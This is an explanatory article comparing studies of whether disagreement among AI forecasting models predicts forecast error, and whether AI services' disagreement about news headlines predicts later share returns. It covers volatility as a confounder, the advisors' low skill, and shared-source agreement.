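Errors were twice as large where the advisors disagreed most. But the errors of the no-change forecast, which ignores the advisors, rose just as much. Disagreement therefore showed which assets were harder to predict, but not when the advisors' judgement was more useful. Among assets with similar past volatility, disagreement had no clear link to error.

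Past volatility, calculated from a price history, predicted forecast error at least as well as disagreement between models did. The average error was 8.0 points for the least volatile quarter of cases and 10.3 points for the quarter with the least disagreement. Volatility's advantage disappears without the first of the four rounds, so it may not last.

The comparison with a forecast of no change is weaker evidence against the advisors than it looks. Half of their average forecasts were within about 3 percentage points of zero, while actual returns ranged from −52% to +206%. The errors of a 3% forecast and a 0% forecast can differ by at most 3 points, so the two columns had to be close. More importantly, the forecasts had almost no skill, with a correlation of 0.03 with the actual returns. Disagreement can hardly identify the cases where the advisors' judgement is good if their judgement is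 rarely good. All seven advisors also ran on versions of Google's Gemini, so the results don't cover disagreement between different companies' models. Ramdowar founded the company that runs the platform.

### Does agreement signal reliability?

In the same data, agreement on whether a price would rise or fall went with higher accuracy only when the predicted direction came from the advisors' average forecast. The average's direction was right 53% of the time when at least six of the seven advisors chose the same direction, and 44% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar used the majority's direction instead, accuracy with less agreement rose to 54% and the advantage of agreement disappeared. The two methods can give different answers when advisors are split, because a few large forecasts can outweigh the majority. If four advisors forecast +2% and three forecast −6%, most expect a rise, but the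 average is −1.4%.

Models can also agree because they rely on the same source. Paleka and colleagues point out the risk that models copy their probabilities from a prediction market. If five models copy the same market, their answers amount to one forecast. Even well-informed, independent forecasters can all miss the same surprise. Ramdowar cites a 2010 article by Lahiri and Sheng, who showed that disagreement among forecasters leaves out the uncertainty from future shocks that affect all their forecasts. For example, seven advisors may agree closely on an airline's profits and all be wrong because of an unexpected war.

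### Disagreement and share prices

Disagreement seems to have more predictive value in the headline study by Cheng and colleagues, which covers 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024. When disagreement among the six AI services' ratings of a headline was one standard deviation higher, the share's return was 0.12 percentage points lower over the following week and 0.33 points lower over the month, excluding the first day in both cases. Disagreement was not significantly linked to the return on that first day.

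This doesn't contradict Ramdowar, because Ramdowar asked whether disagreement predicts the size of the advisors' errors, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether it predicts the direction of returns. They didn't test whether the services' ratings were less accurate when the services disagreed. Their explanation is that when investors' opinions differ and betting against a share is difficult, optimists push its price too high, and it later falls back. AI disagreement could predict low returns in this way even if it were unrelated to how hard the share was to forecast.

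The studies seem to conflict on whether models disagree more about riskier companies. In Ramdowar's data, disagreement rose clearly with past volatility (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.69). Cheng and colleagues found no consistent link between disagreement and company characteristics, including how much human analysts disagreed about earnings. But they mainly compared each company with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between risky and safe companies, and those differences probably explain much of Ramdowar's result. A single headline also gives a model much less information than a full research report. The seven-model study of earnings calls, which found no link between model disagreement and later disagreement among analysts, also used single texts.

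Cheng and colleagues also argue that the disagreement isn't just noise, because services that gave different ratings also gave less similar reasons. On a scale where 1 means identical, the causes they mentioned had an average similarity of 0.30 when their ratings differed and 0.39 when they matched. But each service wrote its rating and reason together, so a service that rated a headline as bad by chance would still write a reason that fitted that rating. The difference in reasons therefore doesn't rule out chance. On the headline about AMC's Saudi joint venture, OpenAI's service and Microsoft's, which also runs on OpenAI's models, gave opposite ratings for the next day. The two may have used different versions, or either might have answered differently if asked again.
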